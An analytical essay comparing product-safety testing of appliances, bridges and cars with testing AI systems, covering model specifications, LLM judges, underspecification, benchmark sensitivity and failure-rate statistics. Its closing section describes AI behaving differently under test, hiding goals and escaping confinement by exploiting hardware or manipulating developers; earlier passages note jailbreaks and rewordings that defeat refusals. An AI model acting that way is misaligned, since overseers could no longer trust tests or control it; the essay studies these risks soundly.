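The limit for this kind of machine is 3.5 milliamperes or 1 milliampere per kilowatt of rated power (up to 5 milliamperes), whichever is greater. The washer-dryer is rated at 1.6 kilowatts, so its limit is 3.5 milliamperes. The technician brings the machine to its operating temperature, supplies it at 233.2 volts (1.06 times its rated voltage), and measures the current with a circuit described in another standard. A reading of 3.6 milliamperes would have failed the machine, but it passed.

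The requirement specifies a quantity, a limit, an instrument and the conditions of the test. Leakage rises with voltage, so a machine that passes the test at 233 volts should also pass at 220. Another competent laboratory using the same circuit should get nearly the same reading.

### Writing the same for medical advice

Suppose the clinic asks a laboratory to confirm that its AI adviser does not give harmful medical advice. The share of answers that harm someone would be hard to measure, because the harm may come days later and depends on facts that the adviser may not have. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for most adults with a headache but dangerous for a patient with a stomach ulcer who didn't mention it. This measure would also leave out the harm done by refusing to answer, so an adviser that refused every question would get a perfect score even if people with chest pain stayed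 at home as a result.

The clinic could instead count the answers that a panel of doctors considers harmful, but it would still need a limit for that count. It might settle for an adviser that does no worse than its own nurses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators of AI often reason this way, and that nobody ever formally certified the people or systems they use as the baseline.

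No one can list all the situations the adviser will face, either. The technician can choose a demanding voltage because physics determines which voltages are more severe, but patients' questions have no such order. An adviser that handles a rare cancer well may still go wrong on an ordinary cough if the patient describes it in slang. This would be a problem even if statisticians could calculate exactly how far to trust a sample of questions.

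The laboratory also needs a way to decide whether each answer is acceptable. Software testers call this a test oracle, and the lack of a reliable one the test-oracle problem. For leakage current, the oracle is a meter reading compared with a limit. For a program that adds up invoices, it can be a second calculation. For medical advice, testers can ask doctors, who are expensive and sometimes disagree, or use a cheaper substitute such as another language model.

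*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how a language model can go wrong as a judge. At the time, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When users described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR. The AI judges marked these answers as violations, though a paramedic would probably have approved them. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the rule and the judges' literal reading of it.

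AI judges also disagree with one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models the whole Model Spec and asked each whether various responses complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

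The judges' disagreement has a large effect on the results. On the questions that most divided five OpenAI models, Zhang and colleagues found that all five failed together 9.7 per cent of the time if two of the three judges had to object, but 49.4 per cent of the time if one objection was enough. The researchers had written the questions to force a choice between two worthwhile values, so judges would presumably agree more often about everyday requests. Still, no laboratory would accept a product test whose failure rate could change fivefold depending on how it combined the readings.

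Testers who lack an oracle, meaning a way to determine the correct answer, can sometimes compare a system's answers with each other. They may not know the right dose for a patient, but they can notice if the system recommends different doses for two patients who differ only in name. This method would miss the error if the system recommended the same wrong dose for both.

### Four meanings of "unspecified"

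People use the word "unspecified" for four different problems with AI, and better rules would solve only some of them.

Sometimes nobody has written the requirement. The clinic may never have decided whether its adviser should tell a parent what their teenage child has asked. Ordinary standards can have such gaps too, as when a committee overlooks waterproof bedspreads. The remedy is to write the missing requirement, but with AI the gap can be hard to notice. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave coding models tasks with unclear descriptions. On average, the models' programs were 2.79 times as inconsistent as they were for the original tasks, which would warn a user who asked for several versions. For a large share of the tasks, however, a model kept to one reading even over 25 attempts, so nothing showed that the description was unclear.

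Other requirements remain imprecise even when people draft them carefully. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test questions, a user asks for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Sensible people would disagree about how far the model should go along with this. The researchers found that when a question divided the models, very different responses could all pass the compliance check. Courts work out what phrases such as "reasonable care" require one case at a time, but a laboratory has to decide whether to issue a certificate before those cases arise.

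A third problem arises when developers know what they want but train the model towards something else. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's published rules already prohibited this, and a clearer rule would not have prevented it. According to Ahmed and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the change to weighting different kinds of feedback wrongly in training.

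*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar example from medical software, in which a system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did predict cancer in the training photographs, so any model trained to be as accurate as possible on those photographs would have used them. But the marks would be missing when the system had to diagnose a lesion before a doctor had looked at it.

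The fourth problem, and that paper's main subject, is that one training process can produce many different models that pass the same tests.

### Fifty models from one recipe

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. To see how much such models differ, they trained 50 image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs, varying only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the parameters' starting values. All 50 identified about 75.9 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so this test would have given a buyer no reason to prefer one to another.

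The researchers then tested the classifiers on damaged versions of the photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 percentage points, more than 20 times as large as before. A classifier's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on damaged ones.

The 50 image classifiers did badly on pixelated photographs, as expected, but by different amounts. If they had learned a misleading pattern from the training photographs, as with the ink marks, all 50 should have shown much the same weakness. Instead, the training did not determine how well a classifier would handle pixelated photographs, so its performance depended on the random seed.

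The team found the same problem in software meant for clinics. It trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point, this time in the last stage of training. The models' accuracy varied more on a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models had similarly reliable confidence levels on four familiar camera types but quite different ones on the new type. A clinic might discover how its model performs on a new type of camera only after switching to one.

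These models are tiny by current standards, but recent work has found similar variation in language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters that researchers trained further to reason in Greek. They did this three times, changing only the seed. Two of the resulting models averaged almost the same score, 76.2 and 76.4, but one omitted the required answer line 10 per cent of the time and the other 3 per cent. The third scored 68.7 and omitted the line 41 per cent of the time. Changing the seed made more difference than any change in the data or method that the researchers tried. But all three models reasoned in Greek every time, which was the main aim of the training. Three runs are too few to say how common such differences are.

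In principle, equal scores can hide large differences. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) describes two hypothetical versions of a language model that are each right 60 per cent of the time, but whose individual predictions overlap only 20 per cent of the time. This is best read as an extreme case, because two models with that accuracy can't overlap any less.

In one respect, learned systems suit type tests better than washing machines do. Every copy of a finished model has exactly the same parameters, so testers needn't worry that quality will decline during production. But if a developer retrains the model and gets the same test score, that score is weak evidence that users will get the same behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing separately for each property that matters in use. They also found signs that a developer could select models with the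 right properties without losing accuracy on the ordinary test. The developer of a frontier model can rarely afford to train 50 versions and choose among them, so it may not know which of the model's behaviours depend on the random seed used in training.

### What counts as a defect

In manufacturing, a defect normally means a departure from the design. If one washing machine in 10,000 leaves the factory without its earth wire, an inspector can compare it with the drawings and see what is missing. (Designs can also be bad, and courts have separate tests for that.)

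A learned system may have no design drawing to depart from, because people designed only the training recipe. The Greek model that left out the answer line 41 per cent of the time came from the same recipe as the one that left it out 3 per cent of the time, and it could turn out worse without anyone making a mistake. Anyone who calls it defective must be comparing it with something other than the recipe, such as other models trained the same way or what its users expected.

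Hadfield and Clark give two reasons why the gap between what designers intend and what AI does is likely to grow. People want AI to solve problems they can't solve themselves, so they often can't describe the right answer in advance. People also use general-purpose systems for things the designers never considered. In both cases, there may be no intended behaviour to compare with the actual behaviour.

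A published statement of intended behaviour can fill part of this gap. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a blog post about the first version of OpenAI's statement, says one benefit of the statement is that people can tell whether a response was intended. If a chatbot refuses to write a violent scene for a novel, for example, the statement may show whether the company would regard the refusal as a fault or as its policy.

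Sometimes the fault is in the specification. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, found two rules in the Model Spec that can conflict. One tells the assistant not to change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. The other says that code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes in code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in reply. The assistant must either make a change the user didn't request or return code that won't run. Since it can't follow both rules, it would make little sense to blame the model.

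The researchers divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model search groups of related rules for conflicts. It reported 13, of which the researchers confirmed five by hand. OpenAI responded positively and began discussing them internally. Five conflicts are not many for a document of this size, though the method could have missed others. Committees of engineers also sometimes write standards that contradict themselves, but they have an easier task. A washing machine does only a few things, while the Model Spec covers almost any conversation, so its rules can apply together in far more combinations.

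### How aviation handles the problem

Aircraft software must meet a stricter rule than household appliances. European regulations require, roughly, that a system safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers show this for ordinary software. They trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, which reveals missing functions. They also trace each line of code back to a requirement, which reveals code that nobody asked for and so helps to rule out unintended behaviour.

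Vidot and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, use the example of a system that finds runways in camera images. Engineers can't describe in words every way a runway might look in different weather and light, so they would train a model on millions of images and hope the images supply what the written requirement leaves out. But nobody can trace a parameter in the model to a requirement, such as recognizing a wet runway at dusk. Without that link, the usual method can't rule out unintended behaviour, which might come from mislabelled images or a poor training process.

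The paper suggests ways to make up for some of this loss. Engineers can define the conditions in which the system will operate and check that the images represent them. For some models, they can prove mathematically that small changes to an image won't alter the result. They can also develop better explanations of how the model reaches its answers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning takes a similar approach, called learning assurance. Applicants have to justify their data and training process, and show that the model still works on data it has not seen.

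This is a serious substitute for tracing every line of code, but it requires a job as well defined as finding runways. Vidot and colleagues also limited their survey to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation in an aircraft. A chatbot's users can ask about anything in dozens of languages, so no one could define its operating conditions in the same way.

### How far published rules work as specifications

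Some developers already have specifications for their models. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organization, notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published documents of this kind for their current models. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic mostly chooses to cultivate good judgement in the model over having it follow clear rules, and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Good judgement may cope better with situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but it gives an inspector less to check. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mixture of background values and explicit rules, and calls the Model Spec a "north star" for how models should behave. A developer can work towards such a goal without ever meeting it, whereas a washing machine has to be below its leakage limit before it goes on sale.

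Both kinds of document can change, and so can product standards. The IEC has replaced the 2019 edition of *Household and similar electrical appliances* that the Guangzhou laboratory used, but the laboratory's report names the exact edition. Xie and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model, so they can't always tell whether the model broke a rule or never learned it.

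OpenAI has tested its own models against the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test conversations on 225 of the document's clauses. In one, a company has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model passes only if it replies with one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses, including its own. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking.

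The model with the best score was also the grader, which is a concern. Ahmed and colleagues provide some reassurance, because when they tested models against their makers' documents, the scores given by a company's own model were close to the average of those given by three companies' models. A bigger problem is that the meaning of 89 per cent is unclear. An appliance maker whose machines failed the leakage test 11 per cent of the time would have to stop selling them. In OpenAI's test, an extra haiku may count against a model as much as dangerous advice, and the conversations are simple and include no attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously and consider the scores more useful for comparing models. Newer models generally did better than GPT-4o.

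Guo and Wolfe also gave the grader a short note for each conversation on what counts as compliance. The notes made the grading more accurate, though in theory the Model Spec should have been enough. Even OpenAI seems to need some further interpretation to turn its document into a test.

Comparing companies is harder still, because Ahmed and colleagues judged each one by its own rules. A company with demanding rules could score worse than one with lax rules, even if its own models were safer. They reported compliance of about 82 per cent for Anthropic's models, 76 per cent for OpenAI's and 64 per cent for Google's. For Google, they used a 2022 list of rules for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan doubts whether the list still applies to the company's models.

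Chan wants companies to report how well their models follow their documents, but warns that this could make the documents worse. A company that expects to publish its score has a reason to write vaguer rules or drop the difficult ones. Regulators should take the warning seriously, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to submit such documents to the EU's AI Office. AI companies write their own documents, whereas a washing-machine manufacturer can't lower the pass mark for its own machine because its rivals also sit on the committee that sets it.

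### Narrow uses and limits on hazards

People can write much better specifications for AI that does one job. In 2018 the FDA authorized software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A laboratory can test this product much as it tests an appliance. In a trial with 900 patients, the software detected about 87 per cent of cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the other patients. The authorization named the camera model, which was sensible given what D'Amour and colleagues found about unfamiliar cameras.

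The clinic could similarly set rules for parts of its adviser's job. It could require the adviser never to recommend more than the maximum daily dose on a medicine's label, and always to tell people with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. Chan thinks companies that build applications may be better placed than model developers to write such rules, because they know their field and serve fewer kinds of users. The rules wouldn't ensure good medical advice, but they would cover some of the worst mistakes.

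Some hazards also have natural limits, even when nobody can define good behaviour. A software firm can deny its coding agent permission to delete databases, and a bank can refuse payments above £500 from an agent that does someone's shopping. An inspector can verify both limits without knowing anything about the model. Chan observes that a ban on certain content is easier to check than a balance between two principles. Such limits are worth having, but they can't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as when the coding agent writes a program with a security hole.

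### Vague words in product standards

A defender of the comparison could fairly object that ordinary product rules also use vague words. Toys and food have to be "safe", and testing them is still useful because precise tests follow from the vague words. BIS, the Indian standards body, publishes an edition of the international appliance standard that requires "adequate protection" against touching live parts. To check this, a technician pushes a finger-shaped probe into the openings with a force of up to 1 newton, or with 20 newtons if it doesn't fit at first. The probe must not reach a live part in either case. Labels must be "durable", meaning still legible after someone rubs them for 15 seconds with a wet cloth and 15 seconds with petroleum spirit. In the United States, a toy for children under three fails if it has a part small enough to fit inside a cylinder about the size of a small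 child's throat.

AI testers can also turn vague words into tests, as OpenAI did with its notes for the grader, but each of these tests covers much less than a product test does. Engineers know how people get shocks from appliances, and human fingers don't vary much, so one probe can test nearly every opening in nearly every appliance. Each of OpenAI's notes covers a single conversation. Guo and Wolfe had 596 of them and still described the result as a "low-resolution view" of whether the models follow the rules.

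## How far a passed test can be extended to untested cases

Even if the clinic had a complete specification for its AI adviser, with an acceptable answer for every question a patient could ask, a tester could try only a tiny fraction of those questions. Any certificate would therefore rest on an inference from the tested cases to all the others. Engineers make the same kind of inference about bridges and cars, usually successfully and from very few tests.

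### A footbridge

Suppose engineers load a new steel footbridge with sandbags, and the middle sags by 3 millimetres at 2 tonnes, 6 millimetres at 4 tonnes and 9 millimetres at 6 tonnes. They can be confident that it would sag by about 7.5 millimetres at 5 tonnes, though nobody has tried that load. They are relying on the physics of beams, which people have checked on many other structures, as well as on the three measurements. They know that sag depends on the load and its position, the span, the shape of the beams and the stiffness of the steel, but not on the colour of the paint. They also know that sag is proportional to load until the steel begins to bend permanently, so a bridge that easily holds 6 tonnes will hold 5.

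The engineers then allow for their own mistakes. Say they calculate that the bridge would collapse under 20 tonnes, and they set the permitted load at 5. They call the ratio between the two, in this case 4, a safety factor. Now suppose that the steel is 20 per cent weaker than they assumed and that rust later takes away a quarter of the remaining strength. The bridge can then carry

20 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 12 tonnes

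If a festival crowd exceeds the permitted load by half, it weighs 7.5 tonnes, and the bridge still stands.

Bridges are usually designed to carry three to six times the calculated load, according to a slide in USENIX's *Learning from other fields*. Engineers learned to leave this much margin after a quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed. Aircraft designers generally use a factor of only 1.5 because extra metal is heavy, and they make up for the smaller margin with better knowledge of their materials and frequent inspections.

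A question on the same slide is what the equivalent of this margin would be in computing. An equivalent is hard to find for a learned system because patients' questions, unlike loads, have no order of severity, so there is nothing to multiply by four. The clinic could demand a failure rate one quarter of the highest it can accept. That would allow for some bad luck in choosing the test questions, but not for a kind of question the testers never thought of.

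### Parnas on software

Even ordinary software lacks much of what makes the footbridge easy to test. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas explained why he thought nobody could trust the shield's software, and his first reason applies to software in general.

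Parnas starts with systems that can be described by continuous functions. As long as the parts stay within their normal range, small changes in the input cause small changes in the output, so the system holds "no hidden surprises". The blog Wordyard (2007) illustrates this with a radio's volume knob. Someone who has heard the radio at two settings knows roughly how loud it will be at any setting in between.

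Digital systems jump from one state to another with nothing in between. Early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have vastly more, but they consist largely of repeated small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software also has a huge number of states but little repetition. For example, a program that charges for parcels by weight might work at 4 kilograms and at 6 but crash at exactly 5, because the programmer wrote one rule for weights under 5 kilograms and another for weights over 5. Parnas thought this difference between software and other engineering was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

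He saw two partial remedies: building software from small, well-organized pieces, and using mathematical logic to prove that a program was correct. He considered logic far from able to handle even small systems, a view that is now out of date. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification, and AI models now write proofs about software much faster than people can. But these proofs cover code that somebody wrote line by line for a stated purpose, and learned systems are not made that way.

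A learned system works mainly by multiplying and adding numbers, so its numerical outputs, unlike those of Parnas's software, usually change continuously with its numerical inputs. But they can change very steeply. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that an attacker can make an image classifier give a picture any label by invisibly altering a few pixels. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between one word and another.

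Parnas also slightly overstated how predictable physical structures are. A slender column can carry a growing load with hardly any movement and then suddenly buckle. Engineers can cope with buckling because they have had a formula for the critical load since the eighteenth century, but nobody has a similar formula for when a language model's answers go wrong.

### Russell on bridges and birds

Stuart Russell thinks that developers should stop building systems that need this kind of testing. He often points out that civil engineers have no separate speciality in bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. He told the Senate that AI was once closer to this ideal. For most of the field's history, researchers built systems from parts they understood and could usually predict whether a design change would be an improvement. Deep learning, which trains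 very large networks of adjustable parameters, replaced this approach with systems whose workings are largely a mystery.

In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell imagines an aviation industry that has bred giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration to certify a bird for passengers, the agency replies that in every test the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. Russell argues that if companies can't make confident statements about safety, the fault lies with the technology they chose, not with the regulator who asks for them.

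This is a fair answer to companies that call safety requirements impossible. But Russell's further claim that properly built systems would need no testing goes too far. Aircraft makers have excellent theory, but they still load a test wing well beyond anything they expect in flight, in case they have missed something. Russell also admits that the alternatives he favours are not ready to replace ChatGPT.

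*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes one of these alternatives. Developers would write a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world and a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof that the AI has only acceptable effects. The proof would cover untested cases as well as tested ones, which no sample of questions can do. But it would hold only as far as the model of the world was accurate. For the clinic's adviser, that model would have to include how patients describe their symptoms and what they do with the advice.

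### Twenty ways of asking

Regulators often hope to judge AI by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a method of scoring. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that this wrongly treats benchmarks like crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers expect it to withstand one at any lower speed, because they know how speed and the car's construction affect the result. Nobody knows which variables would allow similar predictions about an AI model.

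To show how little a benchmark score may cover, the researchers used AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests, based on government regulations and company policies, that a model passes by refusing. They chose 160 requests, ten from each of 16 categories such as self-harm and illegal drugs, and used software to produce 20 versions of each that asked for the same thing but differed in formatting and surrounding words. One might begin "Please assist me in the task that follows" with the word "task" in capitals, while another first told the model it was a helpful assistant. The researchers gave all the versions to 11 language models and had another model, GPT-4o mini, judge the 35,200 responses.

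Most of the models' safety scores differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst wordings. Mixtral 8x7B's score differed by as much as 20 points, or 32 of the 160 requests. Qwen2-7B refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine when the request came in one format but gave advice when it came in another.

The gap between the best and worst of 20 wordings is bound to be larger than the typical gap between two of them. When the researchers compared wordings in pairs, about a quarter of the median model's pairs differed by more than chance would easily explain. They conclude that scores on safety benchmarks do not indicate how a model will behave in use, which is a stronger claim than their results support. A model that refuses 80 to 90 per cent of dangerous requests, depending on the wording, is still probably safer than one that refuses 40 per cent. The experiment is better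 evidence against the narrower inference that a model which has refused a request once will refuse it again if the capitalization changes.

All 11 models were openly released and small, with at most 70 billion parameters. The frontier models of late 2026 are much stronger and may well be less sensitive to formatting. But a frontier model that refuses a request may still comply when asked another way. British government testers, for example, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

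Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators classify applications by risk instead of relying on benchmarks. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, would need supervision by a human expert, and auditors would review the systems' outputs in real use. Low-risk applications, such as tools that summarize documents, would need clear warnings. Supervision is useful only if the expert still reads carefully after many good answers, and the researchers worry that people will approve outputs without checking them.

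### When crash tests mislead

Physical tests can give false assurance too. For years the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, had crashed cars at 40 miles an hour into a barrier that covered 40 per cent of the car's front. By 2012 nearly every new model did well. That year the institute added a test at the same speed in which the barrier covered only 25 per cent of the front, as when a car clips a tree or a pole. Of the first 11 models it tested this way, all midsize luxury or near-luxury cars, only three were rated "good" or "acceptable".

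The narrower barrier missed the main energy-absorbing structures at the front of a car, so the force went into the wheel and the frame around the driver's door. Volvo, whose S60 did well, had been running a similar test since the 1980s. Other manufacturers had built cars that were strong in the places the familiar tests hit, and people had assumed that good ratings on those tests applied to frontal crashes in general.

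Manufacturers then strengthened the driver's side, the side the institute tested. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

Stanovsky and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast. Engineers can extend a crash test's result along variables they have considered, such as speed, but they may learn little from it about one they have neglected, such as how much of the car hits the barrier. They still have a large advantage over AI developers, because they could explain the failures once they had seen them. They knew which part had given way, and a stronger structure would help against a tree as well as the institute's barrier. An AI developer who trains a model to resist one jailbreak can't say with similar confidence which others it will resist.

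### The rule of three

Without a theory of how the product works, a tester can still use statistics. Suppose that a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

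*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a product passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, *n* tests would produce no failures less than one time in 20. For example, if none of 3,000 patients who take a drug has liver failure as a result, the upper bound on the rate of liver failure it causes is about one in 1,000.

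Suppose a chatbot completes 10,000 trials without a harmful answer. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000, so it could give as many as 300,000 in a billion uses. The true number might be zero, but the trials can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need 3 million trials without a harmful answer, and a single harmful answer among them would raise the bound by more than half.

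A laboratory that used this method instead of a type test would have to test 3,000 washing machines to show that fewer than one in 1,000 leaked too much current.

The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. If the clinic's testers write their questions in tidy medical English, a clean record is little evidence of how the model will respond to patients who write in slang. A model that recognizes a test and behaves differently would also violate this assumption.

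The trials must also be independent, and in many AI tests they are not. In their experiment, Stanovsky and colleagues gave each model 3,200 prompts, made up of 20 versions of each of 160 requests. If a model had refused them all, and each prompt counted as an independent trial, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.1 per cent. If the 20 versions of a request counted as only one trial, the bound would be 3/160, or 1.9 per cent. The correct bound lies somewhere between the two and depends on how closely a model's responses to similar prompts are related.

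### Users who look for failures

Some users try to make a system fail, and their prompts are not a random sample. If one prompt in a million gets dangerous help from a chatbot, an ordinary user will probably never send one. But an attacker can try thousands of prompts, vary those that partly work until one works fully, and post it on a forum. The failure rate may then be close to 100 per cent for everyone who copies that prompt.

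Programs that play the board game Go are an example. In *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, an interview with Bello (2024), Russell put the best human players at a rating of about 3,800 and the best programs at about 5,200. On the usual rating formula, a gap of 1,400 points means the human should win about one game in 3,000. Yet Russell's research group found an unusual but legal style of play that lets an average amateur beat such programs. It exploits certain groups of stones that the programs fail to recognize as groups, and according to Russell it would cause a human opponent no difficulty. The programs' thousands of games against strong players had accurately measured their performance only against normal play.

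Washing machines and bridges rarely face people trying to defeat them, but locks and bank vaults do, which is why testing a lock involves someone trying to pick it. Red teaming applies the same idea to AI. It can find faults that random trials would miss, but when it finds none, testers can't use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how the red team's ingenuity compares with that of all future attackers.

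### Two totals of about 270 million miles

Driverless cars show how much evidence a purely statistical case for safety requires. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), noted that American road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

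Kalra and Paddock estimate that a test fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have a good chance of showing that the cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing for them requires less driving. A fleet that drove 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone would show that it injured people no more often than human drivers did. Kalra and Paddock contrast this with parts such as curtain airbags, which can be tested in a laboratory because they are simple enough and engineers can define their working conditions well enough.

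Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This distance is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but theirs is how far a fleet must drive without a death to match human drivers on deaths, while Waymo counted injury crashes over its distance. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would leave an upper bound of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. One death would raise the bound to about 1.76. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo was hardly to blame, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault.

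Waymo's evidence on injuries is strong. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would normally be enough to detect even a 20 per cent improvement in the injury rate. Waymo's result depends on the company's choice of comparable drivers, and it counts crashes with injuries, whereas Kalra and Paddock counted injured people. Neither point is likely to explain an 82 per cent difference.

The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, states this assumption in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo has changed its software and its routes, so its record is an average over many versions of the system. In the same month as the Fortune report, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. A good average over millions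 of ordinary miles had not shown how the cars would handle such a closure.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish this kind of safety by test-driving the cars before selling them. Waymo's record supports their conclusion in one respect, since Waymo built up much of it while carrying paying passengers.

### Faults that every copy shares

Testers of physical goods must also account for differences between units, such as a washing machine made without its earth wire. Copies of a finished AI model are identical, so testers don't face this problem, but any fault in one copy is in all of them.

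Compare a million washing machines with a million copies of an AI agent. Each washing machine has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking down on any day, independently of the others. About 100 break down every day, and repairers can plan for that. The agents share a fault that some event, such as a new date format, triggers on one day in 10,000. They too average 100 failures a day, but they go for years without any and then all fail at once. A test that measured only the average could not tell the two products apart. (Chatbots usually add some randomness to their answers, so a fault may appear in only some replies, but the odds are the same for every copy.)

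Conventional software has already failed like this. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and people could not get into their bank accounts. Russell told Bello that an error of a few keystrokes might have caused around $100 billion in damage, give or take a factor of ten. Testing the update on any one of those computers first would have exposed the fault.

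Physical products can also share a fault when it lies in the design, as with the Samsung washing machines whose tops could come off and the cars that crumpled in the narrower crash test. But physical faults seldom appear everywhere on the same day, because machines wear at different rates and cars crash at different times. Owners of the first products to fail can therefore warn other owners.

Software is easier to repair than physical products. Samsung had to deal with 2.8 million machines, whereas an AI developer can correct every copy of a model it controls within hours, though not copies that other people have downloaded. But somebody has to test the correction too, since CrowdStrike's fault arrived in an update meant to make computers safer.

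## Products that behave differently under test or do harm before sale

Most product testing relies on the assumptions that a product behaves the same way under test as in use, and that it can't hurt outsiders until it leaves its maker. Both held for CrowdStrike's update, so testing it first on one laboratory computer, which no airline depended on, would have been informative and harmless. Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that neither assumption holds for advanced AI.

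### Korzekwa's argument

Rick Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, responded to proposals in which a company builds an AI system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. He calls this the product safety model. The model suits a car with a faulty brake line because the car poses little danger to the public until it is on a public road.

He gives three reasons why an AI system's behaviour under test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. A system may learn a trick that works only in training. One program seemed excellent at classifying images, but it was really timing how long each image took to arrive, because the images came from two databases and one was slower. People may also be unable to judge what a system has produced, as when researchers evolved a working electronic circuit but could not figure out how it worked. Finally, a system whose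 goals conflict with people's would have a reason to hide them.

Korzekwa's example of hidden behaviour comes from the researcher Charles Ofria, who studied simulated organisms that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test environment and stop copying themselves there. They had no goals to hide, so this is an imperfect example of Korzekwa's third reason. But it shows that a test can produce this behaviour without any scheming, if the conduct it checks for is punished only during the test.

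The argument against the second assumption is that a capable system pursuing a goal is likely to seek information and influence beyond its task. It will be hard to confine, because it might exploit flaws in hardware or manipulate its developers. If it escaped, it could do immense harm even if no one had released it. The product safety model prevents harm by withholding influence from systems until they pass a test, so it does not protect against a system that gains influence on its own.

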